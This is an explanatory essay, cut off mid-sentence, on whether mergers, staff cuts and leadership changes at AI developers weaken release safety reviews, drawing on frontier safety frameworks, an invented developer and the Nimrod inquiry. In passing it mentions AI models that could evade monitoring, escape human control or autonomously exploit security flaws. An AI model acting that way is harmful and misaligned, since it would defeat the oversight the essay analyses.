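# Mergers and Reorganizations of AI Research Divisions as Safety Hazards

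## How AI developers decide on model releases and what a reorganization changes

A reorganization is any change to which units a company has, who leads them, whom they report to or who owns them. This includes mergers and large staff cuts. AI developers, the companies that train large AI models, reorganize often. Google combined its two best-known AI research groups in 2023, Meta put its AI teams under one new organization in 2025, and both companies have made smaller changes before and since. In industries with dangerous equipment, such as oil refining, safety engineers treat a reorganization as a possible organizational change hazard, meaning a change to structure, staffing or reporting lines that can weaken the control of serious risks even if the equipment stays the same.

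Whether that idea applies to AI depends largely on how developers decide whether to release a model. The people who test models for dangerous abilities, and many of those who weigh the results, work in the divisions that companies merge, split and cut.

### From training to release

A developer first trains a model to predict text and other data, then trains it further by rewarding good answers and completed tasks, a stage known as reinforcement learning. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* describes precautions at three stages. During research, the company keeps the model in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). Once its own staff start to use the model, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. When outside customers get access, the company adds protections against misuse at scale. A release decision is a decision to make a model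 available outside the developer, or widely inside it. Internal use counts because a model that can break into computers or evade monitoring could do damage before any customer has seen it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is one of the more detailed public accounts of the steps in between. It sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas of ability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, and "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Testers begin with automated evaluations, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. They can follow these with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out the ability. The testers use a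 version of the model that almost never refuses, since refusals would hide what a determined attacker could get from it.

The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also compile a Safeguards Report, which lists how the harm could occur, the safeguards against each possibility, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group's examination of these reports is a launch review, an internal meeting or process for examining safety evidence before a release decision. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision.

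Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a similar process under different names. Staff run "early warning evaluations" and compare the results with an alert threshold, set low enough to leave a margin before the model reaches a dangerous level of ability. If a model crosses the threshold, Google prepares a response plan, usually with new safeguards, and then assesses the remaining risk, which it must find acceptable before release. The review covers only external release for biological, cyber and similar misuse, but also covers high-risk use inside Google for models that might speed up AI research or escape human control. Google may skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

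Both processes leave room for discretion. Google's reviewers may count the added risk of a release as low if another company's public model already has the same ability and weaker protections. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in a comparable case, but only if it confirms the facts, discloses the change publicly and stays more protective than the other developer. Both companies also acknowledge that deciding whether a model is dangerous involves judgement as well as test scores. Changing who makes that judgement can therefore change the outcome, even if the rules and the model stay the same.

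Astra was the first OpenAI model to cross the higher threshold. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and the company had expected to update the framework before any model got there. But it was still rewriting the framework in mid-August, when it already thought Astra might have reached the threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then it had paused two weeks of deployment-focused training and was holding off on its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

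### Safety frameworks and safety cases

Both of those company documents are safety frameworks, which are a developer's published rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding what the results require. The evaluation organization METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first pilot began that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve such policies. METR found that their shared elements include conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations and some form of internal and external oversight.

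A framework is useful mostly because the company commits to a response before it knows the test results and before it faces pressure to meet a launch date. But the company also writes the rules and can rewrite them. Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on changes to the Preparedness Framework and the leadership decides, as they do for releases.

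A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The practice comes from older safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). A safety case covers one system in one setting, whereas a framework applies to every model a company builds. It also supplies the reasoning that test results lack. If a test shows that a model refuses 99 of 100 dangerous requests, for example, the developer has to explain in the safety case why that rate is good enough to release the model to these users. Reviewers can then challenge the explanation.

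Google requires a safety case once a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, by contrast, treats fully rigorous safety cases as an aspiration and offers guidelines for working towards them. The guidelines include a "dissent report", in which a second team member looks for holes in the argument and the training team must answer, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press account. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them, and the veto applies to training, not release.

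Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so safety cases will rest on unprincipled judgement made under heavy pressure to continue. Westover is criticizing a scheme in which outside auditors could halt a company, but the objection applies at least as much to reviews by a company's own staff. If Westover is right, a safety case gives less protection against a change of reviewers than its formal structure suggests.

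### Four questions about the decision right

A decision right is the recognized power to approve, delay or stop something, here the release of a model. Several people usually hold parts of it, and four questions separate the parts:

1. Who produces the safety evidence?
2. Who recommends?
3. Who approves?
4. Who can stop the release?

OpenAI's own staff produce most of the evidence, but some comes from outside. The company's 2025 framework commits it to working with third-party evaluators, where available, on releases it thinks need deeper testing. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a closer arrangement that OpenAI added in November 2026, a pilot in which four organizations, including METR, independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. These assessors are outside OpenAI's reporting structure, so an internal merger would not change who manages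 them, but they still depend on the company for access.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on releases, but the leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, picks its chair and may decide without it, which weakens its position. The chief executive or a designated person approves a release. A committee of the board can delay it until safety concerns are resolved, as OpenAI (2025) told governments ahead of that year's AI summit in Paris, and the full board may reverse a decision. The directors can make little use of either power unless they learn of a problem in time.

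Google's published account is less specific. Its framework leaves approval to "the appropriate governance function" and describes legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation, but it names no person or committee. Google's staff may know who is accountable, but it is hard for outsiders to tell which person or body must answer for a decision and its results. Outsiders therefore have no baseline for judging whether a reorganization moved the power to approve.

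### Five kinds of reorganization, tried on one release

Calder, an invented developer, plans to release a model on 1 June. Its research division trained the model, and twelve testers in a separate safety division write the evidence reports. A review council, chaired by the head of the safety division, recommends whether to release the model. The chief technology officer approves the release, and a board committee can delay it. In April the testers find that the model gives novices some help with dangerous biology. The council asks for a second round of tests on the safeguards by 20 May, but the company reorganizes on 1 May.

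Merging divisions is the most conspicuous way to change how release decisions are made. Calder puts the safety division inside the research division, under the head of research. The same testers write the same reports, but their boss is now someone whose own model is pending their review. The post of head of safety, who chaired the council, no longer exists. If the head of research becomes chair, the council's recommendation comes from the person who built the model. If nobody becomes chair, the council may not meet. The merger doesn't change who can approve or stop a release. A merger can also simplify the process, since two divisions with separate reviews would now share one. Demis Hassabis's memo on the formation of Google DeepMind (Google DeepMind, 2023) gives the need to "simplify the way we make decisions" as one of the reasons for that merger.

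Calder could instead keep both divisions and move only a team. Suppose the biology testers go to one product group and the cybersecurity testers to another. The council then receives two separate reports, each of which may be good on its own subject. Nobody is responsible for assessing the model's combined abilities, so the council has to do that itself or decide without that assessment. Neither group has been assigned the second round of tests, so it falls to whichever group assumes responsibility for it.

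Staff cuts show up least in written records. If Calder lays off five of the twelve testers, including the biologist who was planning the second round, the answers to all four questions stay the same as in April. But the council has no new results by 20 May, and must either ask for a delay or base its recommendation on the old evidence.

The effects of a new leader or a new reporting line are harder to see. Suppose the chief technology officer resigns and a successor starts on 1 May. The successor inherits the right to approve a release but may not know that the council is still waiting for tests. A change of reporting line tends to affect the power to stop a release. If the head of safety used to brief the board committee directly and now reports through the head of product, the committee can still delay the release but may never hear of a reason to. Some changes would not appear on an organization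 chart. For example, OpenAI's chief executive can designate a different person to make the final release decisions.

The last kind is a change of owner. A larger company buys Calder, and the testers and the council carry on as before. The buyer's chief executive can now overrule Calder's chief technology officer in either direction. Calder's board and its committee may disappear unless the buyer keeps them, so the answer to the fourth question could become "someone at the parent company" or no one in particular. Ownership also affects who answers to regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document issued in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the European Union. A buyer that dissolved either entity would have to reassign its duties. The same document lists posts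 whose holders may propose changes to it, including a Head of Preparedness. If one of those posts is eliminated, its right to propose changes needs a new holder.

Real reorganizations mix these kinds. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org* (Goldman, 2025) describes how Meta created Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. Meta gathered its foundation-model teams, its product teams and FAIR, its older research lab, into one organization, added a new lab, and put all of it under a newly hired chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. Because the merger and the change of leader happened on the same day, an observer who later saw a difference in how Meta released models would have trouble telling which had caused it.

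### Main reorganizations, 2023 to 2026

- 20 April 2023, Google: DeepMind and the Brain team of Google Research become a single unit, Google DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis.
- November 2023, Meta: the company breaks up its Responsible AI team and moves most of the members to its generative AI group.
- April 2024, Google: model-building teams and the Responsible AI teams move from Google Research to Google DeepMind.
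- May 2024, OpenAI: the company dissolves its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, after both of the team's leaders leave.
- October 2024, Google: the team behind the Gemini app joins Google DeepMind.
- October 2024, OpenAI: the company closes its AGI Readiness team, which advised on preparing for very capable AI.
- March 2025, xAI: Elon Musk's AI company merges with X, Musk's social network.
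- 30 June 2025, Meta: Superintelligence Labs takes in the company's AI teams, including FAIR, under Alexandr Wang, as Goldman reported.
- October 2025, Meta: the company cuts about 600 jobs in Superintelligence Labs.
- October 2025, OpenAI: the for-profit business becomes a public benefit corporation under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation.
- February 2026, xAI: SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquires xAI.
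- End of July 2026, OpenAI: senior staff in existing teams take over the Preparedness team's work, divided by subject, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*; OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team.

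## The view that reorganization is itself a hazard

Accident investigators and safety regulators in other industries have argued since at least the 1990s that reorganizations can be dangerous in themselves, even if there are good reasons for them and the new structure is better. They reached this view mostly by investigating particular disasters. The leading statement of it is *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft over Afghanistan.

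### The argument

On this view, much of what keeps a dangerous activity under control doesn't appear on an organization chart, which shows who reports to whom. For example, an operator knows which engineer to phone about an odd reading, and a reviewer remembers why the team stopped trusting a certain test. Human Factors 101's *Organisational change*, by a former inspector at HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says that a badly planned change can destroy informal safety processes as well as formal ones.

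Reorganizing breaks some of these arrangements. Planners move posts and budgets, but they can't transfer an arrangement they don't know about, so it survives only if the people involved rebuild it. Written duties can also disappear if they belonged to a post that the new chart leaves out. HSE's *Why is organisational change an issue?* therefore tells employers to identify every key task and make sure it transfers to the new organization.

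The loss then tends to go unnoticed, because many safety duties matter only when something goes wrong. An ordinary day looks the same whether or not anyone is still watching for a rare kind of failure. *Tough Love*, by Whitehead, Jun and Waterson, recounts that Turner studied 84 accidents from the 1960s and 1970s and called this stage the incubation period, in which small failures build up unnoticed until some event exposes them. At an AI developer, staff would probably notice at the next release if nobody called the launch review meeting. They might not notice for years that they had lost the person who knew how to stop a release in an emergency.

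Regulators conclude that if ordinary work won't reveal the loss, someone has to look for it deliberately, preferably before the change takes effect. HSE's *Organisational change and major accident hazards* gives employers guidance on managing such changes at oil, gas and chemical installations, on railways and at nuclear sites. HPOG's *Managing Major Accident Hazard Risks* (2020) assumes that every change, organizational or technical, affects the control of risk in some way.

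Most managers would accept that organization charts are incomplete, but they may dispute how much a typical reorganization destroys and whether staff repair the damage before it matters. Some informal routines are also worth eliminating. After the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) criticized NASA for an informal chain of command that operated outside the agency's own rules. A reorganization that broke up such an arrangement could make an organization safer.

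### How the harm happens

A reorganization can unintentionally reassign decision rights. At the Longford gas plant in Australia, a 1993 restructuring left operators to make more of the judgements in running the plant, whether or not anyone had prepared them to, while the shift supervisor's job became largely administrative. In a different version of this problem, the head of research at Calder, an invented developer, stood to inherit the chair of the council that reviewed the research division's own model.

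Reorganizations especially endanger reviews in progress, because an organization chart lists positions but not unfinished work. Calder's second round of safeguard tests was at risk for this reason. Smaller requests are even easier to lose, since a tester's successor may find a report in the files but no note that a question is still open. The work then goes undone even though nobody refused to do it or cancelled it.

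Companies often respond to gaps like this by adding a committee or a second reviewer, which can divide accountability so that each person reasonably assumes someone else is handling the problem. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, the Nimrod Review's chapter on organizational causes (Haddon-Cave, 2009), describes this in Britain's Ministry of Defence, where successive changes had divided responsibility for risk until it was, in effect, "orphaned", with "everyone involved but no-one responsible".

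A reorganization can also separate experienced people from the work they understand, even if they stay with the company. Esso moved the engineers at its Longford plant to Melbourne in 1992, so operators lost easy access to the people who understood the process best. It also cut the number of supervisors and left management posts vacant. In September 1998 an explosion and fires at the plant killed two employees and injured eight. A fire at the British chemical firm Hickson & Welch killed five people in 1992. Inspectors reported that a recent reorganization was an indirect cause because it had left inexperienced and overworked staff in charge.

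Finally, a reorganization takes up staff's attention. They apply for their own jobs, write transition plans and work out whose approval they now need. A safety task can suffer even if it stays on everyone's list, because people give it less time and do it when they are tired. The effect should fade once the reorganization is over, unless another follows. Repeated reorganizations can leave staff exhausted and disengaged, a condition called change fatigue.

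These accounts show the mechanisms are plausible, but they are weaker evidence of causation. The commission that investigated Longford found that Esso had skipped the risk assessment its own rules required for such changes, but said any link between that omission and the explosion was hard to evaluate.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Small risks to individual safety duties can add up. Suppose a developer relies on 20 duties, such as checking a particular test result or briefing the board committee, and each independently has a 98% chance of surviving a reorganization. The chance that all 20 survive is 0.98^20, or about 67%. The chance that all 20 survive four such reorganizations is 0.98^80, or about 20%.

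The average loss is still small, at 0.4 of a duty after one reorganization and about 1.6 after four. A manager who spot-checked a single duty after the fourth would find it in place 92% of the time and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

The calculation assumes that duties survive or fail independently and that nobody restores a lost one. The table shows the result if either assumption changes or if the 98% is too low.

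| Assumption | All 20 survive one reorganization | All 20 survive four |
|---|---|---|
| Independent duties, no recovery | 67% | 20% |
| Five people hold four duties each, and a person's duties survive or fail together | 90% | 67% |
| Staff restore half of the lost duties before the next reorganization | 67% | 47% |
| Each duty has a 99.5% chance of surviving | 90% | 67% |

If duties fail together, the developer is more likely to keep all of them, but it loses four at once if it loses any. The average number lost stays the same. Recovery helps most if the developer leaves enough time between reorganizations for people to notice what is missing.

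The result is very sensitive to the survival rate, and the 98% here is made up. Losing a duty is also not itself an accident, since it has no effect until someone needs that duty performed. The model doesn't allow for reorganizations that add or improve duties, so it can't settle whether a given merger makes a developer safer overall. It does show why someone could examine each duty separately, find little to worry about, and still be wrong about the whole set.

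### The loss of Nimrod XV230

*Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), a talk to an oil industry conference, describes the loss of XV230, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, on 2 September 2006. Within 90 seconds of finishing mid-air refuelling over Helmand Province, the crew had two warnings, one of fire and one of smoke or hydraulic mist. They sent a distress call and turned towards Kandahar. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe that ran at about 400 degrees, and the fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first warning, and all 14 people on board died.

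Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up the first two phases of the Nimrod aircraft's safety case and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team drew up the third, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes the failings of that safety case. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing it, and very few of them knew it existed. It left 40% of the risks open or badly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft XV230. According to the Nimrod Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, preparing the safety case with proper skill and care would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss.

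Most of the work on the safety case took place during a long series of reorganizations that followed the government's Strategic Defence Review of 1998. In April 2000 the ministry merged the logistics commands of the army, navy and air force into a single Defence Logistics Organisation with about 43,000 staff. Its first chief, General Sir Sam Cowan, set a target of cutting its output costs by 20% within about five years. This was in addition to a 3% cut in the defence budget over three years and an assumed 3% a year in efficiency savings for four years. By mid-2002 the new organization had launched more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives but had met only about a quarter of the target. Cowan's successor, Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger, responded by speeding up the programme, which now included staff cuts of 20% to 40%.

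The ministry also changed who looked after safety. It set up about 100 project teams, each with wide freedom to manage its own equipment, and removed layers of management that had audited and advised such teams. In 2000 it abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF. The Chief Engineer had personally chaired reviews at which senior officers had to defend the airworthiness of their aircraft, and those reviews ended with the post. In 2002 a new joint centre absorbed the RAF's flight safety inspectorate, but the centre could audit only the higher headquarters and had no authority to inspect air stations. By June 2004 a pilot with no engineering background was chairing the airworthiness committee for fixed-wing aircraft, a role the Chief Engineer had previously held.

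Haddon-Cave links all this to the fire through the people responsible for the safety case. George Baber, who led the Nimrod team, had to deliver savings, support operations in Iraq and Afghanistan, and keep 30-year-old aircraft flying past their planned retirement. His formal letter of responsibilities from November 2003 had 31 paragraphs, and airworthiness came last. The officer in charge of the aircraft's engineering was preoccupied with negotiating support contracts. They left much of the safety case to a safety manager who had too little supervision. Baber's line managers from 2002 until 2005 were a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot, who were in no position to question an engineer's handling of airworthiness. Haddon-Cave concluded that organizational failures were a significant cause of the loss and partly explained, but did not excuse, the two officers' personal failures.

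### How well the link holds

The link from the safety case to the fire is fairly strong, since the case covered the risk that killed the crew and failed to deal with it, but the link from the reorganizations to the safety case is weaker.

Some of the changes came too late to explain why the team made the mistake in the safety case, which by Haddon-Cave's own account was complete by the start of 2005. One of the ten steps that Haddon-Cave says weakened the airworthiness system was the removal of the two-star officer between Baber and the head of the logistics organization, after which Baber felt "abandoned". The ministry made that change on 1 April 2005. The break-up of a headquarters office that engineers at the bases had relied on also dates from about 2005. These changes may have made it less likely that anyone would catch the mistake later. Haddon-Cave accepts that it is hard to say what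 any of the ten steps did individually, and bases the conclusion on their combined effect.

The danger had also gone unnoticed under the old structure. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* reports the Review's finding that design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989 all played a crucial part in the loss. Haddon-Cave regards the 1990s as the high point of the RAF's airworthiness system, yet the flaws went uncorrected throughout that decade, so keeping the Chief Engineer might not have saved XV230. It is more plausible that the reorganizations spoiled the safety case, which was a new opportunity to find the flaws.

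The Nimrod force also showed signs of strain before the merger. In July 1998 an airworthiness review team reported low staffing, declining experience and poor morale, and officials dismissed its concerns as emotive. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, an unsigned campaign page, traces the failures to a supply policy of 1987–88 and accuses Haddon-Cave of disregarding the evidence for that date. The 1998 report supports the milder claim that the fleet was overstretched before most of the reorganizations, but it doesn't establish when the decline began.

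Some of the poor work was also done outside the ministry. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes the Review's finding that BAE Systems "bears substantial responsibility" for the safety case's failure. The ministry's reorganizations could have made it a less careful customer, but they don't explain why BAE's staff did a bad job.

A more basic difficulty is that the reorganizations, the budget cuts and the two wars happened at the same time. Haddon-Cave says that the search for savings drove most of the reorganizing, but he does not try to estimate the effect of either alone. The Review is good evidence that reorganization and cuts together can weaken safety work, but much weaker evidence that a merger of two divisions would do so at a rich AI developer that keeps all their staff.

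The Nimrod case also qualifies the idea that the damage is invisible. The Nimrod team did well in two audits, in February 2004 and September 2005, which supports this idea, but such audits tended to concentrate on procedure, and others had noticed problems. In December 2002, consultants criticized the ministry's confused safety responsibilities. The logistics organization disclosed in its own safety report for 2003 that some aircraft had gone without safety improvements for lack of money. Hardly anyone saw the specific danger in XV230's fuselage, but people who looked for the general weakening could see it, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to assess a reorganization in advance.

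### Evidence that doesn't start from a disaster

Accident reports are a biased sample of reorganizations because they leave out the many that did no harm. Most large organizations have reorganized in the past few years, so an investigator who starts from a disaster will usually find that a reorganization preceded it.

Rangaraj Ramanujam, a management researcher, studied errors before they had caused a disaster. Purdue University's *Managers* (2003) describes the study, which used internal audit data from 80 units of a large financial institution. Ramanujam counted "latent errors", meaning major departures from procedures, professional standards or regulations. Units that had gone through large changes in top management, technology or structure had more latent errors, even when the changes were intended to reduce errors. A few units reduced their errors despite large changes.

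This is better evidence than another accident report, though it comes from one institution and the errors it counts are not accidents. Part of the effect could come from staff breaking new rules they hadn't yet learned, and troubled units may be more likely to get new managers. Ramanujam cautions that change is neither necessary nor sufficient for a bad outcome. The study is some evidence that reorganization raises risk on average, but the size of the effect on severe accidents is unknown.

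### What the argument asks for

Investigators who hold this view still accept that organizations need to change. Haddon-Cave describes change as necessary and good in any organization if it is properly planned and managed. The government's response to the Nimrod Review was partly a reorganization, since it included a new military aviation authority (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The Gray report, another major report on British defence, called for extensive change in the ministry's equipment and support organization. RUSI's *Two major reports on UK defence acquisition, two contrasting visions of reform* contrasts that advice with Haddon-Cave's finding that constant change had done serious damage.

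The practical disagreement is over whether to assess a reorganization as a whole or only the measures within it. Cowan told the Nimrod inquiry that the 20% target had needed no risk assessment of its own, because each measure under it would get one. Haddon-Cave rejected this because separate assessments, even good ones, would not have covered the strain of carrying out hundreds of measures at once in a newly formed organization. His position seems right, and it applies whether a developer reorganizes several times in two years or makes a single large change.

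In April 2000, the month the Defence Logistics Organisation was created, Britain's civil nuclear industry began requiring an assessment of organizational changes that might affect safety. The Ministry of Defence introduced a similar requirement in 2006, the year it lost XV230.

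## The view that consolidation makes responsibility clearer

Executives who merge AI divisions tend to argue that a company with two research labs and several separate review teams makes slow decisions that nobody is fully responsible for. They expect combining these groups to make the company safer as well as faster. Haddon-Cave's finding of "orphaned" responsibility at Britain's Ministry of Defence gives this view some support.

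### The reasons companies have given

Google's first reason for the merger was speed. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, predicted that one team with Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", as quoted in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023). In the memo that Google DeepMind published the same day, Hassabis argued that building more capable AI responsibly required faster work and closer collaboration. He also announced a board to oversee the new unit's research, but didn't say who would be accountable for a model release.

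Accountability became an explicit aim a year later. In April 2024, Pichai told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to a central Trust and Safety group. Pichai expected these moves to create "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level".

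Alexandr Wang of Meta put more emphasis on team size. In an October 2025 memo quoted in *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more* (Nusca, 2025), he told staff that in a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" and each person would be "more load-bearing".

OpenAI's reason for consolidating in July 2026 had more to do with safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) quotes Chen as wanting safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. In a memo that WIRED's Maxwell Zeff saw, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around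 safety today than ever before".

Google again emphasized speed the following month. Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu would run Google DeepMind and oversee Gemini model development, frontier research and the Gemini app. Pichai wrote that the unit had to "continue to move fast and with clear purpose".

Executives write these notes partly to reassure people, so the notes are weak evidence of why a company acted, though the arguments in them could still be right. Those arguments cover ownership, duplicated work, access to models, and delay, and a reorganization could improve some of these and not others.

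### One owner instead of two

Suppose Calder, the invented developer, releases its model and a novice uses it to get help with a dangerous pathogen. The head of research says the safety division cleared the model. The head of safety replies that the research division never delivered the safeguards the testers had assumed. Both may be telling the truth. If one executive had run both divisions, the board would know whom to question, and that executive couldn't blame a colleague. Consolidation should also help before the release, because an executive who is solely responsible for the result has more reason to ask what the testers haven't finished.

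This works only if the owner has authority that matches the responsibility, including control over the launch date and the money for extra tests. Someone above the owner must also be able to judge the decision and impose consequences. If either condition is missing, naming an owner only determines in advance who will be blamed.

If a merger makes ownership clearer, staff from different teams who are asked separately who can approve a release should name the same person more often than they did before the merger. Each release decision should record that person's name and reasons, and the board should call that person in after a bad release. An organization chart with one name at the top doesn't show that any of this happens.

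The companies' public statements don't establish single ownership either. Kavukcuoglu is now responsible both for building Gemini and for its main app, but neither Pichai nor Hassabis said in August who approves a release. In 2024 Pichai divided responsibility staff between Google DeepMind and Trust and Safety. That split isn't single ownership, though responsibility could still be clear if each group knew where its job ended.

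When OpenAI denied disbanding the Preparedness team, it told Constantin's publication that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin had objected that no single team had an overall view any longer. Jain could have that view herself if she had enough time and staff to combine the three sets of findings, but sharing a boss doesn't guarantee that this happens.

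### Two labs, two standards

If two labs in a company each train a large model, the company needs two large allocations of chips, and the labs may apply different safety standards. A product team that one lab turned down could then try the other. Pichai's 2024 changes addressed both problems by concentrating the most compute-intensive model building in one place and giving product groups a single point of access to the models. Google was also standardizing its launch requirements for AI features.

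Consolidation would make releases safer only if some of the computing power it saved went to safety testing instead of all going into a larger model. The common standard would also have to be at least as strict as the stricter of the two it replaced, and the merged division could just as easily adopt the laxer one. Reviewers would have to reach the same verdict on the same model whichever product team submitted it. Google (2026) describes expert reviews that check its AI launches against its responsibility standards, but a description of the procedure can't show how consistently reviewers apply it.

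A company can also adopt a common standard without merging its labs. Google's chief executive could have imposed one set of launch requirements on both labs and left each able to criticize the other. A common standard is a weaker answer to the argument about chips, since the labs would still compete for them.

### Safety staff beside the model builders

Testers who first see a model when it is finished can describe its faults, but by then changes are expensive. Staff who work beside the builders can hear about a planned training run, examine unfinished versions and object to a choice of training data before the company has paid for it. The argument is stronger when release cycles are shorter, because a two-week handover to a separate division would take up 8% of a six-month cycle but a third of a six-week cycle.

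If Chen is right, OpenAI's safety staff should now get access to models earlier before launch, and more of their findings should change how the company trains those models. The number of delayed launches would be a poor measure, because fewer delays could mean that staff were fixing problems early or that they had stopped objecting. Counting the serious faults that outsiders find after release would help, because these should become rarer if staff are fixing problems early but not if they have only stopped objecting.

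Some Google staff evidently believe that access matters. In late August 2026, Google was preparing to move about 90 people who assess the risks and social effects of AI out of Google DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes team members who feared losing access to the Gemini developers' work. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying, and Google refused. Their fears don't prove that the move did harm, but they presumably knew how their work depended on that access.

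DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reports internal concern that the team would become less independent. A safety team can move away from the people building the models and still lose independence if its new managers have interests of their own. This complicates the usual picture, in which safety staff give up some independence in return for being close to the models.

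Google said it was bringing its responsibility teams "closer together", which would strengthen their influence on safety. In 2024, Pichai had wanted such teams closer to the models. Either kind of closeness could help, but Google has used closeness to justify moves in opposite directions, so it needs to specify what access staff will gain and lose.

### Slow decisions and slow repairs

A structure that slows releases can also slow repairs. Suppose users find a way around a model's safeguards. The model team has to retrain the model, the product team has to install the new version, and reviewers have to check that the repair hasn't broken anything. If each group answers to a different executive, the flaw may remain unfixed while they argue about priorities.

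Pichai's 2024 changes came soon after a failure of this general kind. Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* reports that Google had paused Gemini's image generation because it was producing historically inaccurate pictures of people. The timing makes it plausible that the failure influenced Pichai, but it doesn't show that the old structure caused the fault or delayed the response.

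Wang's remark about conversations follows from the number of possible pairs in a team. Twelve people can form 66 pairs and seven can form 21, so cutting about 40% of the team removes about two-thirds of the possible one-to-one conversations. A company could test whether this helps safety by measuring the time from the discovery of a dangerous flaw to a working repair. If only the time from finished model to launch gets shorter, the reorganization has sped up launches without making the company safer.

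Companies can also speed up repairs without making releases easier. Calder could let one authorized person withdraw a model or install an urgent fix but still require several people to approve a launch.

### What it costs to leave a structure alone

Keeping the existing structure also carries risks. People leave, the company outgrows its procedures, and disputes over who owns what can last for years. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes something like this at Google DeepMind. By August 2026, Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, an engineer had described working 60-hour weeks for a long time, and several prominent researchers had left. Safety investigators often attribute exhaustion and the loss of experienced people to reorganizations, but a company can evidently suffer both for other reasons.

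It is less clear that the structure was to blame. Google had already consolidated this lab twice, in 2023 and 2024, partly to make it faster. Three engineers told Nolan that the delays came from a failure to prioritize coding abilities, which Google's leaders could have corrected without moving any teams. The engineers also said that Google usually responds to poor performance with "a huge reorg". If so, Google may reorganize whether or not the structure is at fault.

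A late model is mainly a commercial problem. Google said Gemini 3.5 Pro was still in testing, and a few more weeks of testing could even make it safer. A better safety reason to reorganize would be a known flaw that went unfixed because two divisions disputed who was responsible for it, or a release that went ahead because nobody knew who could stop it. Google's notes to staff from 2023, 2024 and August 2026 contain no such example.

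### Fewer chances to object

The main reply is that objections often arise in the conversations that Wang wanted to reduce. Many of those conversations probably waste time, but some are the only way that a person outside the decision learns of a plan and points out a danger. A manager can't easily tell in advance which ones.

Staff also have to feel free to speak. Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Balesni wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to OpenAI's oversight bodies a week after the company fired them from safety and alignment jobs. They say that staff used to be able to raise concerns and disagree openly, but that the handling of the firings made former colleagues afraid to. They are one side of a dispute about their own dismissal, and firing three people is not a reorganization. Still, if they are right, fear can keep staff from raising concerns, and counting review meetings before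 and after a merger would not detect that.

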